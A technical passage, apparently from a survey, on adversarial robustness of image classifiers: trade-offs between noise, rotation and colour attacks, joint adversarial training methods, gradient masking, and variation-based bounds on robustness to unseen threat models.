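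In some tasks, the attacker can give the image generator the correct answer as an input. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) attacks systems that map the road from a car's cameras. Its attack searches near the latent code of a real scene, using a diffusion model that receives the true road layout and must generate a scene that fits it. A further term favours plausible changes to the road surface, such as shadows and texture. The correct map stays the same as long as the generator follows the layout, which is easier to check than whether an abstract image of a lizard still shows a lizard.

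## Why robustness to one kind of change can weaken another

A defence against one kind of image change sometimes makes a classifier more vulnerable to another. On MNIST, for example, l_∞ training made classifiers more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh proved that on some simple datasets, every classifier must trade one kind of robustness for another. They and later researchers also found this trade-off on photographs, where it was usually milder.

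### Two defences that exclude each other

Their dataset, adapted from one by Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature x_0 and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with probability p_0 and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean y · η and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p_0 = 95%, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has mean 200 · y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the class 98% of the time. The best classifier uses both the sum and x_0, and is right about 99% of the time.

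Now suppose one adversary can add l_∞ noise of up to 0.04 (twice η) and another can add l_1 noise of up to 2.

| Classifier | No attack | l_∞ noise of 0.04 | l_1 noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x_0 | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 98% | 2% | 98% |

The l_∞ noise is too small to change the sign of x_0, but it can push all the weak features in the same direction, moving their sum from 200 to −200. The l_1 noise is just enough to change x_0 from +1 to −1, but it moves the sum by at most 2.

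No cleverer classifier does better. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for this pair of attacks the average of the two error rates is at least 50%, which is what a classifier gets by always answering +1. The proof compares two attacked inputs:

1. The l_∞ adversary takes an input of class +1 and subtracts 0.04 from every weak feature. The weak features now have exactly the distribution of class −1, while x_0 still has that of class +1.
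2. The l_1 adversary takes an input of class −1 and reverses the sign of x_0. Again x_0 has the distribution of class +1 and the weak features have that of class −1.
3. The two results have the same distribution, so the classifier answers +1 equally often on both. That answer is right for the first and wrong for the second, so the two accuracies add up to 100%.
4. The same holds with the classes swapped. Accuracy under the two attacks therefore adds up to at most 100%.

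Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. Their proof holds for any classifier and any amount of training data, so a larger network or a better training method cannot remove the trade-off.

### Hiding the strong feature

They proved nearly the same result for l_∞ noise and rotations with shifts. The features form a two-dimensional grid, and x_0 is normally distributed around y instead of being exactly +1 or −1. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them doesn't help a spatial adversary, which can gain only by moving x_0 to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

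A classifier that looks for x_0 in its usual place may then find a weak feature instead. The adversary has 49 positions to choose from, so it can nearly always find a weak feature that looks like the strong feature of the other class. Checking all 49 positions helps little, because weak features vary so widely that a value near +1 or −1 does not stand out. The classifier can ignore those positions and add up the remaining weak features, but l_∞ noise of 2η defeats that strategy.

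The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. For N = 49, Tramèr and Boneh numerically estimated the minimum at about 42.5%, even though one classifier can keep its error below 10% under the noise and another can do so under the shifts.

### What the toy dataset can show

The theorems prove that the data alone can cause a trade-off, but they don't prove that this happens with photographs. In the toy dataset, every feature fails under one of the two attacks. People can recognise photographs that are slightly noisy or slightly tilted, so real images must contain features that survive both changes. Tramèr and Boneh accept that their distributions are much simpler than real data, but they hypothesise that current networks rely on superficial statistics that behave like the toy features.

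The result also depends on the attack sizes. With the l_∞ noise lowered to 0.03, the l_1 noise raised to 3 and x_0 correct 97.7% of the time, a suitable classifier kept a union accuracy of at least 65%.

Stutz and colleagues' objection to the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues also applies here. Adding l_∞ noise of 0.04 makes the original class the less probable one for about nine inputs in ten, because the weak features together outweigh x_0.

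### Joint training on real images

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks against several attacks at once. "Max" training runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss. "Average" training trains on all the results. On CIFAR-10, the noise radii were 4/255 for l_∞, which is half the usual radius, and about 7.8 for l_1. On MNIST, they were 0.3 for l_∞, 2 for l_2 and 10 for l_1. The spatial attack could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels.

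The last column of the table gives the union accuracy that one network would reach if it matched each specialist on that specialist's attack and its failures under the different attacks fell on the same images as often as possible.

| Attacks | Best network trained on one attack | Average training | Max training | Without a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: l_∞, l_1 and l_2 | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
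| MNIST: l_∞ and spatial | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10: l_∞ and l_1 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10: l_∞ and spatial | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Training on several attacks together works better than training on any one of them, and on CIFAR-10 it falls about five points short of the ideal. Robustness to one attack and robustness to another are therefore far from mutually exclusive. Even the CIFAR-10 network trained only on l_1 noise kept 53.4% accuracy under l_∞ noise, though the two attacks are supposedly incompatible.

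Part of the remaining gap seems to come from the training rather than from the images. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% training accuracy, so they could satisfy both demands on images they had seen and lost accuracy only on new ones. They also missed an easy trick. A rotated or shifted image has black filler at its edges, so a system could send images with filler to the rotation-trained network and all others to the noise-trained one. Its accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, would be about 77%, compared with 73% for the jointly trained networks. (An adversary who picks the worse attack for each image might still do more damage.)

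### Gradient masking on MNIST

The gap of nearly 20 points for the three kinds of noise on MNIST has a more specific cause, gradient masking, which occurs when a network has adversarial examples nearby but its gradients don't help an attack find them.

Most pixels of a handwritten digit are exactly 0. The network trained on l_∞ noise of up to 0.3 learns filters that output zero for any pixel below 0.3, which removes most of the noise. An l_1 or l_2 attack can push a few pixels past 0.3 and activate the filters. But the filters have zero gradient at a pixel value of 0, so PGD has no gradient to use in choosing which pixels to change. Under l_2 noise, the network's accuracy was 78.1% against PGD but 14.0% against an attack that uses only the network's predictions, not its gradients.

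The jointly trained networks learned the same filters. With max training, accuracy was 75.7% under l_2 PGD but fell to 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh added other l_2 attacks, because training on gradient attacks had rewarded the network for blocking them. The network trained only on l_2 noise fell only from 74.7% to 71.8% in the same comparison, so its robustness was mostly genuine. An evaluator who tests joint defences with gradient attacks alone may therefore miss the conflict.

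### Random rotations over the full circle

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations of up to 180 degrees instead of the worst rotation within 30 degrees. As they trained networks on wider rotations, robustness to small l_∞ noise fell. As they trained on larger noise, random rotations changed the networks' answers more often. They saw this pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet. Rotation-equivariant networks also lost noise robustness.

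Their CIFAR-10 results for one network design put sizes on the effect. The noise has the usual radius of 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered | l_∞ noise | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Noise added to rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Noise first, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
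| Rotations first, then noise | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Rotations first, then both in rising steps | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Training on noise alone lowered accuracy under rotation by less than one point. The losses were much larger when the network was trained on images that were both noisy and rotated. It was 12 points less accurate under noise than a network trained only on noise, and 30 points less accurate under rotation than one trained only on rotation. Training on noise and rotation in turn did not help, because the network kept only the robustness it had learned last.

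Kamath and colleagues' remedy is to make training harder in steps. Each time the learning rate falls, the rotations get wider (120, 150 and then 180 degrees) and the noise gets larger (2/255, 4/255 and then 8/255). When training started with rotations alone, this recovered four of the 12 points and nine of the 30.

The drop is much larger than the five points that Tramèr and Boneh measured. The full circle and the doubled noise radius probably explain some of the difference. The training task was also harder because each image had both changes at once, while the tests applied them separately.

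Kamath and colleagues also proved a limited trade-off on a toy dataset. Their rotations rearrange the weak features and leave the strong one in place. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the error rate under noise is η, accuracy under rotation is at most η · p / (1 − p). With p = 95%, a classifier that is 97% accurate under noise can be at most 57% accurate under rotation. But a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% in both tests. So when the strong feature is reliable, the theorem rules out only the last few points of accuracy in both tests at once. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* assumes noise of at most 4/√d, which is 0.04 when d = 10,000, the same value as before.

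### Mixing two changes in one image

In Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attacks, the adversary applies two kinds of change to the same image, using a fraction β of the first kind's budget and 1 − β of the second's.

Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of l_p noise does no more damage than using the more damaging kind alone. Suppose the first attack at full strength can lower the score of the correct class by at most a, and the second by at most b. The mixture uses the first attack at a fraction β of its full strength and the second at a fraction 1 − β. Each attack's damage shrinks in proportion to its strength, so the mixture lowers the score by at most β · a + (1 − β) · b, which is never more than the larger of a and b.

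The damage done by a rotation or shift need not be proportional to its size. In the toy dataset, moving x_0 to a neighbouring position may do as much damage as moving it anywhere else in the range. With N = 49, that short move uses 2/49 of the spatial budget, or about 4%, and leaves about 96% of the noise budget available. Combining the two attacks can then change answers that neither could change alone at full strength.

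| Network with max training | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: l_∞ and spatial | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10: l_∞ and spatial | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10: l_∞ and l_1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The real networks behaved roughly as the linear theory predicts, dropping only three points for the two kinds of noise and much more for noise with rotation. The mixed spatial attack was a fairly weak search, since it tried random rotations and shifts and then added noise to each.

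Linearity matters for the first result. The toy classifier that kept at least 65% union accuracy is non-linear because it uses only the sign of x_0, which limits how much l_1 noise can reduce its accuracy. A mixed adversary can still defeat it by using one third of the l_1 budget to move x_0 to 0 and two thirds of the l_∞ budget to move the average of every weak feature to 0. The input then contains no information about its class, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

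*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) examines an adversary who applies both kinds of perturbation to the same input, one after the other. In a simple statistical setting, no linear classifier does better than chance against this adversary. An adapted version of TRADES was the strongest of the defences tested on real networks.

### Later methods for joint training

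Max training runs each attack separately to the end and compares the results. *Multi steepest descent*, or MSD, which *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* introduced, makes the comparison at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. Take three trial steps from there, one suited to each of the l_∞, l_2 and l_1 norms.
3. Project each trial step onto the ball for its norm.
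4. Keep whichever result has the highest loss, and repeat.

An attack can thus start by making small changes across the whole image and end by concentrating on a few pixels. MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 with the usual radii, compared with 40.6% for the best simpler method. On MNIST, it reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1%.

That lead was much smaller in a later comparison. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, started from one CIFAR-10 network trained on l_∞ noise and trained it for three more passes through the data with each method. SAT picks one norm at random for each batch of images. E-AT, their own method, alternates between l_∞ and l_1 and leaves out l_2.

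| Further training | Unaltered | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Average | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Max | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

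All five methods finished within two points of one another. They raised accuracy under l_1 noise by about 40 points and lowered it under l_∞ noise by three to five. The trade-off between types of noise on CIFAR-10 is therefore small, and almost any joint method gives a defender most of the benefit. E-AT's advantage is that it needs only about a third as much computation as max training. With a much larger network, it reached a union accuracy of over 51%.

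E-AT can leave out l_2 because of the geometry of the balls. A linear classifier that gives one answer throughout the l_∞ ball (radius 8/255) and the l_1 ball (radius 12) also gives it at every point between them. The largest l_2 ball that fits inside this combined region has a radius of about 0.61, above the usual 0.5, while the largest that fits inside the union of the two balls alone has a radius of only about 0.22. Neural networks are not linear, so this is a rule of thumb for them, but the l_2 column of the table supports it.

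Work since then has made modest gains. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) replaces SAT's fixed probabilities with a bandit algorithm that chooses each attack based on the results of earlier choices. *S2O* (2026) extends RAMP, Jiang and Singh's method for several norms, with a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to specialised parts of the network. It raised union accuracy over the three norms from MSD's 15.2% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 35.8% to 39.7% on ImageNet-100.

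Networks trained against one norm remain vulnerable to attacks in others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their robust accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average when scored by their worst norm instead of by l_∞ alone. The l_∞-trained models were consistently weakest under l_1 noise.

Training for robustness at one radius can weaken robustness at another, even under the same norm. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of several l_∞ radii. The network trained at 1/255 kept 86.8% accuracy at that radius and 20.5% at 8/255, while the one trained at 8/255 kept 80.3% at 1/255 and 43.1% at 8/255. They also built a single network that takes the radius as an extra input and adjusts its internal features accordingly. It scored 87.5% at 1/255 and 45.2% at 8/255, better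 than the networks trained specifically for those radii.

The strength of an attack is unknown in deployment, so the radius would have to be guessed. Hou and Liu report that their network also works when the guess is wrong. But their design does not always match networks trained at a single radius. With a larger network on TinyImageNet, it had 21.8% accuracy at radius 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the network trained at that radius.

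### Noise and colour

The conflict is sharper between noise and colour. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) explain it using the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels. For small l_2 noise of radius ε, the worst-case loss rises by about ε times the length of g, so a robust network needs a short gradient. But the loss must still change along some direction u that separates the classes, so g · u must be at least some constant C. The shortest gradient that does this points along u and has length C/‖u‖.

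A network that ignores colour changes must have a gradient at right angles to every colour direction. If u points partly along such a direction, only the rest of u can contribute to g · u, so the gradient must be longer to keep g · u the same. For example, if u makes an angle of 30 degrees with the only colour direction, the part of u at right angles to that direction is half as long as u. The gradient must then be twice as long, and the same noise does twice the damage.

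The argument applies only to small changes and shows harm in only one direction. Full invariance to colour makes noise more damaging, but training against noise shrinks the gradient, which can also reduce sensitivity to colour. This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that networks trained against noise were partly protected against ReColorAdv.

Xie and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks jointly on two kinds of noise and five colour attacks, including ACE, which shifts colours across the whole image. A network trained on l_∞ noise alone kept 25.5% accuracy under that noise.

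| Joint training method | l_∞ noise | ACE | Average over all seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

RAMP matched the noise specialist but had almost no robustness to ACE, and MNG, another joint method, showed roughly the reverse pattern. Xie and colleagues' own method, TaFD, uses the fact that noise mostly changes fine detail while colour attacks change large areas evenly. A small classifier predicts which group of attacks was used on an image and sends the image to layers trained for that group. TaFD had the best average in five of six combinations of dataset and network, but it scored 12 points below the noise specialist under l_∞ noise.

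The attacks in another experiment were ACE, StAdv, an on-manifold attack and two kinds of noise. TaFD averaged 28.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.1% for average training. Xie and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but TaFD's cannot exceed the 15.2% it scored under l_∞ noise.

Routing also gives an adversary a second target. When Xie and colleagues attacked the small classifier and the main network together, the small classifier almost always misidentified l_∞ noise, but the network's robust accuracy did not fall. They suggest that altering noise to resemble another attack makes it less effective. Their noise attacks all used gradients, with the routing step approximated, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful check for gradient masking.

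## How feature variation bounds the loss of robustness

Joint training requires the defender to know the attacks in advance. A network trained against only one threat model can lose robustness when the adversary has a wider choice of changes. Dai and colleagues derived an upper bound on this loss from how far the network's internal features can move. The bound is too loose to predict real losses, but it led to a training method that improves robustness to attacks left out of training.

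### Splitting the gap

Suppose that the source threat model S lies strictly inside the target T. The defender can measure the adversarial risk under S on a sample of images, written L̂_S(f), but cares about L_T(f), the expected risk under T on new images. The difference has two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [ L_T(f) − L_S(f) ] + [ L_S(f) − L̂_S(f) ].

The right-hand bracket is the sampling gap, which arises because the defender has a limited number of images. Earlier theory had already bounded this gap. The left-hand bracket is the threat-model gap, which would remain even with unlimited data. If the adversary is weaker than the defender assumed, so that T lies inside S, the threat-model gap is zero or negative, and only the sampling gap can make robustness worse than the defender expected.

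One CIFAR-10 network trained on l_∞ noise had a cross-entropy loss of 0.93 under that noise and 5.13 when the adversary could also use StAdv warps, so the threat-model gap was about 4.2. For comparison, a network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30.

### Variation and the bound

Write the classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where the feature extractor h turns an image into a list of numbers and g classifies that list. The variation of h over a threat model N is

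V(h, N) = E_x [ max_(x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x)) ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖_2 ].

This is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image x, averaged over all images and calculated without the labels.

The bound also needs two Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. The loss changes by at most ρ times the distance between two outputs of f, and the output of g changes by at most σ times the distance between two feature vectors. For cross-entropy computed from the network's raw class scores, or logits, ρ is √2, about 1.41. The derivation has four steps:

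1. For a given image, let x₁ be the version in T with the highest loss and x₂ any version in S. The worst loss in S is at least the loss at x₂, so moving from S to T raises the worst loss by at most loss(f(x₁), y) − loss(f(x₂), y).
2. By the definition of ρ, this difference is at most ρ · ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖_2.
3. By the definition of σ, that is at most ρ · σ · ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖_2.
4. Because T contains S, both x₁ and x₂ belong to T(x), so their features are no farther apart than the most distant pair in T(x). Averaging over images gives

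L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T).

The argument works for any x₂ in S, so choosing the one whose features are closest to those of x₁ gives a tighter bound. Dai and colleagues also prove this version, which replaces variation with a Hausdorff distance that measures how far the features of T(x) can be from the nearest features of S(x). When S and T are the same, this distance and the real gap are both zero, but variation may be large.

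Both versions limit only the rise in loss. A network that gives every image the same output has zero variation, and its loss does not rise when the adversary gets stronger, but it labels only one CIFAR-10 image in ten correctly. Variation comes from *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), which studies classifiers that must work on kinds of data absent from training. That theory pairs variation with "informativeness", which measures how well a feature distinguishes the labels. The adversarial version has no such measure, so the defender must check separately that the source risk is low.

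Variation also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by ten and having g multiply its inputs by ten leaves the classifier unchanged, but V falls tenfold and σ rises tenfold, so only their product matters. Dai and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by treating the logits as the features, so that g is the identity function and σ is 1.

### From source variation to target variation

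A defender who does not know T cannot compute V(h, T). An expansion function s bounds it using the source variation, which the defender can estimate. It must satisfy three conditions:

- s is increasing, and s(v) ≥ v for every v ≥ 0.
- s(0) = 0, and s(v) approaches 0 as v does.
- s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T) for every feature extractor h that the defender might end up with.

If such a function s exists, the threat-model gap is at most ρ · σ · s(V(h, S)). Lowering the source variation then lowers the bound, even if the defender never knows T. Whether s exists depends on the two threat models and the kind of extractor.

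### Linear features

The simplest extractor is a weighted sum of the pixel values, h(x) = w · x. We ignore for now the rule that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Within an l_∞ ball of radius ε, h increases most when every pixel value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds ε · ‖w‖_1. The opposite change subtracts the same amount, so the variation over the ball is 2ε · ‖w‖_1. In an l_2 ball of radius r, h changes most along the direction of w, and the variation is 2r · ‖w‖_2.

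Suppose the source is the l_∞ ball with ε = 8/255, and the target adds the l_2 ball with r = 0.5. Since ‖w‖_2 is at most ‖w‖_1, the variation over the l_2 ball is at most r/ε, or about 16, times the variation over the l_∞ ball. So s(v) = 16v is an expansion function. The ratio reaches this bound when h depends on a single pixel value, which the l_2 adversary can change by 0.5 and the l_∞ adversary by 0.03. If all 3,072 weights are equal in size, ‖w‖_2 is ‖w‖_1 divided by √3,072, and the variation over the l_2 ball is 0.29 times that over the l_∞ ball, so adding the l_2 ball doesn't increase the variation. But a defender who wants a guarantee for every w must still use the slope of 16.

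The same slope holds for any number of linear features, because enlarging the l_∞ ball by a factor of r/ε makes it contain the l_2 ball, and linear features change in proportion to the change in the image. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists when the source is any l_p ball and the target adds any other l_p ball. Their theorem also assumes a limit on how much more strongly the features respond in some directions than in others, but the enlargement argument shows that this assumption is unnecessary. For this pair of balls, their formula gives a slope of at least √3,072, or about 55.

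In the opposite direction, from l_2 to l_∞, the slope grows with the number of dimensions. Dai and colleagues drew 100 random linear extractors and compared an l_2 source of radius 0.01 with an l_∞ target of radius 0.05. The smallest slope that covered all 100 extractors was about 21 in 25 dimensions and 39 in 100 dimensions. Enlarging the l_2 ball until it contains the l_∞ ball gives upper limits of 25 and 50.

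Even a one-pixel shift of the picture has a finite slope for linear features. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the shift moves h by at most ‖w‖_1. Noise can move h by up to ε · ‖w‖_1 in the other direction. The variation over noise and the shift together is therefore at most (1 + ε) · ‖w‖_1, which is about 16.4 times the variation over noise alone. (If the noise must keep values between 0 and 1, the factor can roughly double.)

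In the earlier example of an edge between black and white, a one-pixel shift changes 32 of the 1,024 pixels by 1 each. If h is the average of those 32 pixels, the shift moves it by 1, while noise moves it by 0.03 in either direction. If h is the average of all 1,024 pixels, noise still moves it by 0.03, and the shift moves it by no more than that.

The argument uses only the fact that pixel values have a limited range, so it is not specific to shifts. The same slope works for a target that contains every possible image, against which no classifier can do better than one that ignores its input. An expansion function can therefore exist even when no useful classifier can be robust to the target, and the bound is useful only if the slope times the source variation is small.

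### When no expansion function exists

Deep networks can compute features that no weighted sum can. If every original photograph in a set differs from every shifted copy by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, the l_∞ balls of radius 8/255 around the originals do not overlap those around the shifted copies. An extractor can then output 0 throughout every ball around an original and 1 throughout every ball around a shifted copy.

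This extractor has a source variation of 0, but a one-pixel shift moves its feature by 1. An expansion function would need s(0) ≥ 1, but the definition requires s(0) = 0. So no expansion function exists for any class of extractors that includes this one, and a large enough network can represent this extractor. The example is awkward for the theory because noise training ideally produces features that stay constant within each ball.

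Dai and colleagues prove the simplest such case, in which the source threat model contains only the unaltered image. Every feature extractor then has zero variation under the source, however much its features vary under the target.

Any method must assume something about the target. *HYPO* (2024), which applies the original theory of variation to new kinds of data, notes that no method can generalise to an arbitrary distribution. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) instead assumes that the learner has some form of access to the perturbation set during training, though it does not know the set in advance. The learner therefore does not need to infer one threat model from another.

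Trained networks may happen to avoid such extreme features. To find out, Dai and colleagues saved 315 snapshots of CIFAR-10 networks during adversarial training and measured each one's variation over the source and over the target. They drew the lowest straight line through zero that stayed above every point. The plots show how steep that line has to be for networks trained this way. They cannot establish an expansion function for deep networks in general, because such a line exists for any finite collection of networks with non-zero source variation. Dai and colleagues list establishing one as an open problem.

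The line fitted poorly when the source was StAdv. The ratio of target to source variation was much higher for networks with a source variation close to zero, where the definition is strictest because s must fall to zero.

### How good the predictions are

Dai and colleagues used these slopes to predict the loss on several targets, each of which also includes the source. They did this for one network with ordinary adversarial training and one trained for low variation.

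| Source and target | Ordinary: predicted | Ordinary: measured | Low variation: predicted | Low variation: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ 8/255 to l_∞ 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| l_∞ 8/255 to l_2 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| l_∞ 8/255 to StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| l_2 0.5 to l_∞ 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| l_2 0.5 to l_2 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
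| l_2 0.5 to StAdv | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

Ten of the twelve predictions are above 2.30, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability, so they do not rule out a network that does worse than guessing. The other two, for the larger l_2 ball, are below 2.30, but they are also below the measured loss, so they cannot be valid upper bounds. An attack may find less than the worst-case loss but never more, so the measured target loss is not too high. The estimate of the source loss or of the variation must therefore be too low. The error is more likely in the variation, since a gradient search for the two most distant feature vectors may also stop short of the true maximum.

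The slopes implied by these predictions support that explanation. Doubling the radius of the l_2 ball doubles the variation of any linear feature, but the implied slope for that change is only about 1.1. From l_2 to l_∞ the implied slope is about 16, although linear features allow no more than 3.5. Dai and colleagues suggest that the straight-line trend appears because neural networks are piecewise linear. A slope of 16 means that these networks are far from linear across the l_∞ ball, whose corners lie at an l_2 distance of 1.7 from the centre, more than three times the training radius.

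Similar bounds are loose even when the threat model stays the same. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, trained a linear classifier on a fixed feature extractor and bounded how much noise could raise its loss. They took an extractor trained against l_∞ noise on CIFAR-100 and reused it for CIFAR-10. Noise raised the loss by 0.74, while their bound was about 8.6.

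Nern and colleagues also give a condition for individual images, which concerns the predicted label and not the loss. Let W_j be the weights that the linear classifier uses for class j. Its answer y stays the same if the change in the image moves the features by less than

min_(j ≠ y) [ f(x)_y − f(x)_j ] / ‖W_y − W_j‖_2.

If the features are the logits themselves, the denominator is √2. A prediction whose logit leads every other by 3 therefore withstands any image change that moves the logits by less than 2.1, whether the change is noise, a warp or a recolouring. The condition is not necessary for robustness, since many images that failed it still withstood the attack. With an extractor trained on ImageNet, almost no CIFAR-10 test image met it.

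### Training for low variation

Variation regularisation adds the source variation to the training loss. For each training image, the network minimises

max_(x′ ∈ S(x)) loss(f(x′), y) + λ · max_(x′, x″ ∈ S(x)) ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖_2.

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. To compute the second, PGD starts from two random points in the ball and moves both at once to push their features apart. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is similar to Yang and colleagues' invariance penalty for rotations, but it compares any two altered versions of an image rather than an altered version with the original.

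The table gives results for a ResNet-18, a standard medium-sized network, on CIFAR-10. In every column except the first, an image counts as correct only if the network also withstands the noise it trained on. The union covers all the listed attacks.

| Trained on | Unaltered | Training noise | l_∞ 12/255 | l_2 1 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
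| l_∞ 8/255, regularised | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| l_2 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| l_2 0.5, regularised | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 67.3% | 11.8% |

The largest gains are against warps, which neither network saw in training. ReColorAdv causes almost no failures beyond those from noise, as expected if the two threat models overlap heavily. The gains also reflect real changes in the network's predictions. Shrinking all its logits would lower its variation but leave every predicted label, and so every accuracy, unchanged.

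Regularisation lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three points when the source was l_2 noise and by ten when it was l_∞ noise. A smaller λ reduces both this loss and the gain in robustness. For the l_∞ network, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 gave 79.4% accuracy on unaltered images and a union accuracy of 8.3%. Over three random seeds, the l_∞ experiment gave an average union accuracy of 13.4% with regularisation and 2.2% without, so the improvement is not due to a lucky seed.

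On other datasets, the benefit ranged from moderate to slight. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, union accuracy with an l_∞ source rose from 25.7% to 31.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by under three points. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 3.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by six points.

A defender who knows the attacks can do better by training on them. Max training on all the listed types of attack gave the same CIFAR-10 network a union accuracy of 27.2% and 77.8% on unaltered images, so it beat the regularised l_∞ network on both counts. (In that comparison Dai and colleagues give the regularised network 10.6% instead of 12.6%, although leaving out the training noise should have raised the figure, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

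Gradient masking does not seem to explain the improvement against noise, because the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack found no failures that the gradient attacks missed. Dai and colleagues did not report a gradient-free test against warps.

Regularisation also helped a network trained against recolourings withstand a longer attack. Without regularisation, a network trained on a 10-step version of ReColorAdv kept 86.6% accuracy against that attack but only 39.1% against 100 steps. It had evidently adapted to the short attack without becoming robust to the full set of recolourings. Regularisation raised accuracy against 100 steps to 72.9%.

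Finding the two most distant points takes further gradient steps, so training can require up to three times as much computation. For l_2 noise, using a single step for both the attack and the penalty gave a union accuracy of 10.1%, nearly as good as using ten. Single-step training did not work well for l_∞ noise.

The penalty combines well with perceptual adversarial training, which bounds a learned distance between images instead of a pixel norm. At a small training bound of 0.5, adding the penalty raised union accuracy over l_∞ noise, l_2 noise, StAdv and ReColorAdv from 2.1% to 24.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%, though accuracy under l_∞ noise fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. Doubling the training bound without the penalty gave a union accuracy of 27.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images was just 71.6%. Adding the penalty at that larger bound raised union accuracy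 by only one point. The penalty is therefore useful mainly because it lets a defender train with the small bound and keep good accuracy on unaltered images.

### Threat models that do not contain each other

The 2022 bound requires the target to contain the source, so it cannot compare a network's loss under noise alone with its loss under warps alone. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed this requirement by adapting the bound of Nern and colleagues. Let L₁ and L₂ be the adversarial risks under two threat models N₁ and N₂, with L₁ the higher, and let h now be the network's logits. For n images drawn at random, with a chosen level of confidence,

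L₁ − L₂ ≤ ρ · (1/n) · Σ_i [ d₁(x_i) + d₂(x_i) ] + D,

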